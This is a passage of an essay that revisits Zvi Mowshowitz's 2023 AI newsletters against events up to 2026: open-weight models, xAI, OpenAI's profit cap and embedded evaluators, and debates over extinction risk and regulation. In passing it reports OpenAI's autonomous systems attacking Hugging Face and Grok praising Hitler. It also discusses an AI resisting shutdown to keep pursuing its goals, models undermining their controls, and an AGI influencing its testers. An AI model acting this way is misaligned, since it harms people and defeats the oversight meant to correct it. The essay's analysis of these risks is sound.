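Developers built on LLaMA. On 10 March, a day after *AI #3*, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. Storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 shrank the model from about 13 gigabytes to less than 4. Three days later, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions using examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The Wikipedia copy at iiab.live describes Alpaca as comparable to that OpenAI model at modest cost. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) also covers Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. When judged by GPT-4, Vicuna reached more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, though a model used as a judge may reward fluent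 style as much as accuracy.

In the interview, shawwn had predicted that someone would apply RLHF to such a model within two years. Meta did so in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 with a chat version. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described Meta's open 405-billion-parameter model as competitive with the best closed ones. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*.

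Meta then turned towards closed models, and in 2026 turned partly back. In August, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a case for openness (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* that the company had also promised to release a new model's weights. Three weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would open its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

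On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta had given the model extra safety training first. Even at 4 bits per weight it would fill about 400 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. By withholding its best model, Meta has accepted part of the case against openness, but users can still remove the extra safety training from the model it released.

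### "The worst possible thing"

Mowshowitz made that case most fully in *AI #2*, where he criticized Elon Musk. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015. According to Mowshowitz, he did so out of fear of AI, because he distrusted Google's dominance and wanted the technology to be open source and available to everyone. In early 2023 Musk approached Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left Google's laboratory DeepMind, about building a rival to ChatGPT with fewer restrictions on what it could write. Musk thought ChatGPT was "woke". He also said that week that AI stressed him out and that the government should regulate it.

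Mowshowitz called the plan the worst thing someone with Musk's beliefs could do. He thought Musk shared his premises that AGI could destroy everything of value and that faster development makes this more likely. He added that another well-known competitor makes all the others hurry, and that nobody can contain a dangerous technique once it is public. He rejected the argument that widely shared AI would prevent any one company from dominating, saying that if everyone has a powerful AI, the person who uses the fewest safeguards dies along with everyone else.

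That last step depends on how many groups there are. If 100 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With three groups it is about 3 per cent. But this calculation applies only if a single careless group is enough and the others can't stop it. For deepfakes and spam, Mowshowitz expected defence to keep up with attack, so his argument against Musk works only if much more capable systems will favour the attacker. He argued that they will, because such a system would be able to outwit everyone trying to restrain it. Musk could accept all of this and still think that leaving AGI to Google was worse.

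Mowshowitz consoled himself that OpenAI had already done most of the damage by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He hoped that a newcomer with less money than those companies would probably not change much and would resemble the open-source models that lagged behind. Musk founded xAI that March and in July announced a team that included Babuschkin. But the company raised about $12 billion in 2024 and built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors, about 50 times as many as Meta had used for the largest LLaMA. When it released Grok 3 in February 2025, it was competing with the leading AI companies.

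The worry about carelessness also proved justified. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, formerly Twitter, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI did not become the fully open company Mowshowitz dreaded, since it released the weights of older models and kept its newest ones closed. It also did not take a lasting lead. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which would have been racing without Musk. He very likely made the race more expensive, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without him.

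### Two generations behind, and China

*AI #2* also reported the investor Elad Gil's forecast that Google, Microsoft and perhaps one or two others would dominate language models because nobody else could afford to compete. He expected cheaper alternatives to trail by about two generations. The forecast fit early 2023 well, when GPT-4 was days from release and the best open model was roughly level with GPT-3.

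It no longer does. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. That is much less than two generations, unless every update counts as one. Benchmarks may overstate how good the open models are, but they would have to be very misleading for the forecast to be right. Gil was more accurate about who would lead, since a few very rich companies and their partners still do.

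Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model Raschka put at three months, is Chinese. Mowshowitz had written in *AI #2* that if censorship was as strict as it appeared, China would "prove unable to deploy anything all that useful". A chatbot called ChatYuan had gone online on 3 February 2023, and its company soon had to suspend it for breaking the law. He argued that training could make a model follow the censors' rules by default, but not when determined users tried to make it break them, and that a Chinese company couldn't risk mistakes. He thought this would be excellent news because China would be out of the race and its companies would have to get very good at making models obey rules.

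Mowshowitz's forecast was conditional. He wrote that the task would be impossible only if the authorities didn't compromise a little. They did compromise, and a technical standard published in February 2024 asks developers to show that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and gives acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a wider sample. A company can meet such a standard with ordinary training and filters, even if a determined user can still get round them. But in the summary at the top of *AI #2*, Mowshowitz had dropped the condition and reported as news that China was "choosing censorship and social stability over AI development".

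## The argument over extinction risk and regulation

Mowshowitz objected so strongly to Musk's plans because he thought AGI could well kill everyone. In *AI #2* and *AI #3* he argued this against OpenAI, which partly agreed with him, and against several sceptics. He also discussed regulation, which he distrusted even when it might slow AI down.

### OpenAI's plan

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing increasingly strong systems so that people and governments could adjust while the stakes were low. OpenAI promised to grow more cautious as it approached AGI and to act as if the risks were existential. It capped its investors' returns, and the nonprofit that governed it could override commercial interests. Its charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and start helping it. OpenAI also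 favoured independent audits before releases, and said reviews before training might become important "at some point".

Mowshowitz called the statement a pleasant surprise. He was especially glad that OpenAI acknowledged existential risk and the danger of having only one chance to get AGI right. But he objected to learning by gradual deployment. He argued that each release speeds up development and draws in competitors, and that safety methods developed on weak systems will mostly fail on much stronger ones. He also argued that when a release finally is dangerous, the company probably won't notice right away, so it can't learn from that mistake.

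The race between Microsoft and Google supports the first objection. The other two depend on danger arriving fairly suddenly, because otherwise smaller accidents would give some warning. One such accident happened in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the attack shook the field, and Altman then promised outside evaluators much more access. So people can learn from a failure short of catastrophe. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose long before the final version of the model, so a test just before release couldn't have caught it.

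In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they leave researchers less time to prepare for dangerous AI. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its predicted date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though Alexander thought this was probably an overreaction. He also pointed out that OpenAI's argument for gradual release supports waiting until society has adapted to one system before releasing the next, but OpenAI was about to announce GPT-4 only months after ChatGPT.

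Alexander also made the best case he could for OpenAI, which was that careful developers with a two-year lead might do better to use it just before AI becomes dangerous, when there are systems worth studying, than to slow down now. He doubted this would work, because rivals kept catching up within months. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that oil companies are always doing harm, whereas AI research may become directly dangerous only later, so an AI company could sensibly plan to change course. This is a fair objection to the comparison with oil companies, but it doesn't address the complaint about lost time.

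### The profit cap and the auditors

Mowshowitz rightly doubted that OpenAI's cap on profits would last. The cap had limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. When OpenAI introduced it in 2019, it said that everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, and that if OpenAI succeeded, this would be orders of magnitude more than it owed investors and staff. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the arrangement had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. OpenAI completed the restructuring that removed the cap on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company in ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring.

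How much the nonprofit lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps entitled investors and staff to at most $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid its owners $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but would receive $1.3 trillion from its 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would now receive $260 billion. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up some of the difference in the first case. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of OpenAI's potential profits lie in futures where it makes more than $1 trillion, which are where the nonprofit gave up the most.

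OpenAI had also defended the cap as a safety measure, because a company that can't keep unlimited profits has less reason to release something catastrophic to make more money. Altman cited competition as a reason to remove the cap, but competition strengthens the incentive the cap was meant to limit. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's board now includes Paul Christiano, whom Mowshowitz had named in *AI #2* as a well-informed optimist.

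OpenAI has partly kept its promise of independent audits. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and catch what it has missed. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz had been more concerned about timing. He thought the outside check had to come before training, because a dangerous AGI could influence the people testing it through the test, and by then it could already be too late.

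On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

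Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. The programme is closer to what he wanted in 2023 than a test just before release, since assessors will look at training itself. But he had wanted a check before training began, and the assessors will study models that OpenAI has trained or is already training.

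### Aaronson's 2 per cent

Scott Aaronson, who was on leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, used the figure of 2 per cent in two different ways. In one post he wrote that he might accept a risk of catastrophe as high as 2 per cent, his "Faust parameter", to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In another, written in early March, he estimated a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave it a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity, and so favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

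Aaronson was optimistic mainly because he rejected a practical version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He granted that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips could exist, but he thought intelligence and morality usually develop together and that separating them takes effort. As evidence, he wrote that the academics who became Nazis were mostly mediocre, while most highly intelligent people saw the Nazis for what they were. He also expected future AIs to have several goals, or goals that could change. He thought that if one of those goals was the pursuit of wisdom, moral truth would keep the AI from killing people for raw materials.

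Mowshowitz accepted some correlation between intelligence and morality in people with a decent upbringing, but he thought it was weak. Scientists who fled Hitler may only have been protecting themselves, and many intelligent people misjudged the Soviet Union. He asked whether anyone is so intelligent that we should give them absolute power. He also argued that having several goals doesn't make an agent safer. An agent scored on min(*a*, *b*), the lower of its scores on two goals, still has a single thing to maximise. And an agent that wants to pursue wisdom has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it couldn't pursue wisdom afterwards.

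These replies show that Aaronson hadn't established that AI would be moral. They don't settle how likely a dangerous goal is, because the orthogonality thesis is only that an intelligent agent could have such a goal, which Aaronson had already granted. Mowshowitz then supposed that Aaronson was right about morality and everything else, and still put the chance of extinction at "maybe… 25%". This was an intuitive estimate, based on how many other things could go wrong. It shows how little Aaronson's argument moved him, but it provides no independent reason to prefer 25 per cent to 2.

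The two men were also estimating slightly different things. Mowshowitz was estimating the risk if someone builds AGI, and he noticed that Aaronson's 2 per cent included futures in which nobody does. Aaronson's figure implies a 4 per cent risk once AGI exists if the chance of building it is 50 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk if that chance is 20 per cent.

### Kelly bets

Alexander responded to Aaronson with an essay called "Kelly Bets on Civilization". The Kelly rule tells a gambler how much to stake on a favourable bet to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a bet pays even money, the chance of winning is *p* and the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

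*p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 98 per cent chance of winning, the gambler should stake 96 per cent. Under the rule, the gambler stakes everything only if a win is certain, because log(1 − *f*) falls without limit as *f* approaches 1.

A gambler who stakes everything on each of 50 such bets multiplies their wealth about 400 trillion times on average. But the chance of winning all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, and a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. Someone who stakes 96 per cent of their wealth each time and loses once still ends up with about 8 trillion times their starting wealth.

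Alexander argued that civilisation should take most of the bets that science offers, because it can recover from losing them, but that with AGI it might lose everything, including the chance to make later bets. Mowshowitz liked the comparison but thought it obscured the real disagreement. The Kelly rule, read literally, forbids staking everything even at a 1 per cent risk. Yet he wrote that he, Alexander and Aaronson would all accept that risk, and would all want to wait if it were 10 per cent.

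They could accept it because humanity might otherwise destroy itself in some other way, and AGI might prevent that. If building AGI adds a 2 per cent chance of extinction and removes a 2 per cent chance from other causes, the overall risk is unchanged and the choice depends on AGI's benefits. Mowshowitz thought 2 per cent was a reasonable, even low, estimate of the chance that a safe AGI would prevent such a disaster. He wrote that if he calculated the danger at 2 per cent, he would accept the terms and throw a party. But he and Alexander put the risk at least ten times higher than Aaronson did.

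### Hanson's case

Robin Hanson, who had complained about Mowshowitz's choice of opponents, set out a much more developed sceptical position in "AI Risk, Again". He compared AI with three earlier changes: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In his work on economic history, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen under industry, and he expects AI to bring another such jump. But he thinks such growth comes from many innovations spread across many competing organisations. If so, no single AI would get far enough ahead to take over, just as no single farm or factory did.

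Hanson also argues that we already live with something like superintelligence, since large companies can do things no individual could. In his view, people survive alongside these companies because they compete, depend on law and find it hard to conspire. He expects the same to be true of AIs, and he expects humans who own property to do well from the growth even after AIs do most of the work. He thinks a machine could suddenly improve itself beyond everyone's control only through a leap in ability quite unlike the way technology has usually advanced.

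Mowshowitz called this an excellent statement of Hanson's position and hoped for a new debate with Yudkowsky, but he didn't answer it there. Since then, several companies have built models of similar strength and none has held a lasting lead, which fits Hanson's account. His conclusion about human property is less secure. Farmers competed with one another and still took much of the land where foragers had lived. Humans would need the AIs, or whoever controls them, to keep enforcing human rights after human labour stopped mattering, and competition alone doesn't guarantee that.

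Hanson's timetable looks even weaker. Mowshowitz reported that Hanson didn't expect AGI until 2150 and thought it would almost certainly not arrive within thirty years. In November 2026, NPR described a report that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. The report had raised concern that leading companies were close to having AI build its successors by itself. Hanson could be wrong about the date and still be right about competition, but if AGI arrives earlier, there will be less time to find out whether he is right.

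### What experts thought

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #3* that very few AI experts put the risk below 2 per cent, and cited a survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, with a median of 5 to 10 per cent. He had the median right, but the survey doesn't support his claim that very few were below 2 per cent. Grace's group contacted researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them replied, about 17 per cent. The median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5 per cent. Of those who responded, 48 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, but a quarter put it at zero.

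A larger AI Impacts survey in late 2023 drew replies from 2,778 researchers. The median estimate was again 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question described the disaster. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are good evidence that the worry was common among researchers, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since few respondents had studied it closely and a small change in wording could double the median.

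### Bad takes

Mowshowitz listed bad arguments partly so that he wouldn't have to answer the same ones every week. The list shows that many prominent people had dismissed the danger on poor grounds. One entry was the question of what Yudkowsky had ever coded. Another was the claim that a language model only produces words and words can't hurt anyone, although such models could already write computer code for people to run.

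The list can't show that the danger is real, because people also make bad arguments for true conclusions. Its links led to the arguments and not to Mowshowitz's answers, so readers had to take his verdicts on trust. One entry reads, "It's fine, we'll have multiple AIs and they'll keep each other in check." This is roughly Hanson's theory without the history and economics, and listing it as an error doesn't refute the full version, which Mowshowitz had called excellent earlier in the same post.

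Mowshowitz gave the most space to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had been mocking fears of AI on Twitter. He accused Andreessen of reasoning that AI isn't dangerous because, if it were, authoritarian government would be justified, and authoritarian government is bad. This is a fallacy. If only a world government could stop a comet, someone might still prefer to risk the comet, but disliking world government would not change the comet's path. Mowshowitz added that most people he knew who feared AI also disliked state control, and so had no political motive for inventing the threat.

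Andreessen made another argument in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published that June. He wrote that fear of AI deciding to kill people is a category error. Evolution gave living things a drive to survive, he argued, but AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and it has no more wants than a toaster. He also complained that believers in extinction risk had no testable hypothesis and couldn't say what would prove them wrong.

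Andreessen's first point is weak, because the danger Mowshowitz described requires only a system that chooses effective steps towards a goal. A chess program isn't alive and may want nothing, but it still blocks its opponent's plans because doing so helps it win. Andreessen's demand for tests was fair, though, and researchers have since begun to meet it. Apollo tests one part of the theory by looking for models that undermine their controls, and finding none would count somewhat against the theory.

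Other critics wrote that people who really believed AI would kill everyone would turn to violence. Mowshowitz answered, in a section headed "We Reject Violence As We Do The Devil", that violence would only make things worse and that he had seen no actual calls for it from people worried about AI. He feared that someone who already believed in the danger might hear the critics' argument often enough to believe it too.

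### Regulation

On 26 February the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, called for governments to consider pausing the wide release of new AI systems while research continued. They compared releasing a chatbot to millions of people with selling a drug before its trials. Mowshowitz thought their article was bad because it relied on harms such as persuasive falsehoods, cheating at school and floods of machine-written stories, which he considered manageable or not serious enough to justify a pause.

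Even so, he would have welcomed the pause, because it would have slowed development and investment in it. The two positions are consistent, but a practical objection to his reason is that a ban on release doesn't stop a rich company from training stronger systems in private. He also believed that a dangerous model could do harm before anyone released it.

He also rejected the United States Food and Drug Administration as a model for regulating AI. He thought it had caused many deaths during the Covid pandemic by obstructing tests, vaccines and treatments, and that such agencies fail so predictably that nobody should expect an AI agency to learn from its mistakes. He recognised that people who fear extinction might want an agency that obstructive for AI, but he thought it would only gain time.

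He applied the same reasoning to the European Union, where the lawmakers leading work on the AI Act had proposed in February to class systems that write complex text without human oversight as "high-risk". Mowshowitz argued that no language model could reliably obey every European rule on speech, so rules like the EU's data protection rules would probably amount to a ban. He thought the EU usually ruined things, but that doing so might help in this case.

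No EU-wide ban followed, though Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring and Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July. The Act that came into force in August 2024 dropped the idea of treating every text generator as high-risk. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer new general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring.

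Public opinion in the United States was closer to Marcus's view than to Andreessen's. In a Monmouth University poll that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #2*, only 9 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, down from 20 per cent in 1987, while 46 per cent expected equal amounts of both and 41 per cent expected more harm. The poll also found that 55 per cent favoured a federal agency to regulate AI. Mowshowitz wrote that the public mostly had near-term risks in mind, but 55 per cent in the same poll were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence.

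A later poll found fewer pessimists but hardly more optimists. In a 2025 Gallup survey for Bentley University, 31 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good and 57 per cent thought it did equal amounts of both, which leaves about 12 per cent who thought it did more good than harm. In another Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.
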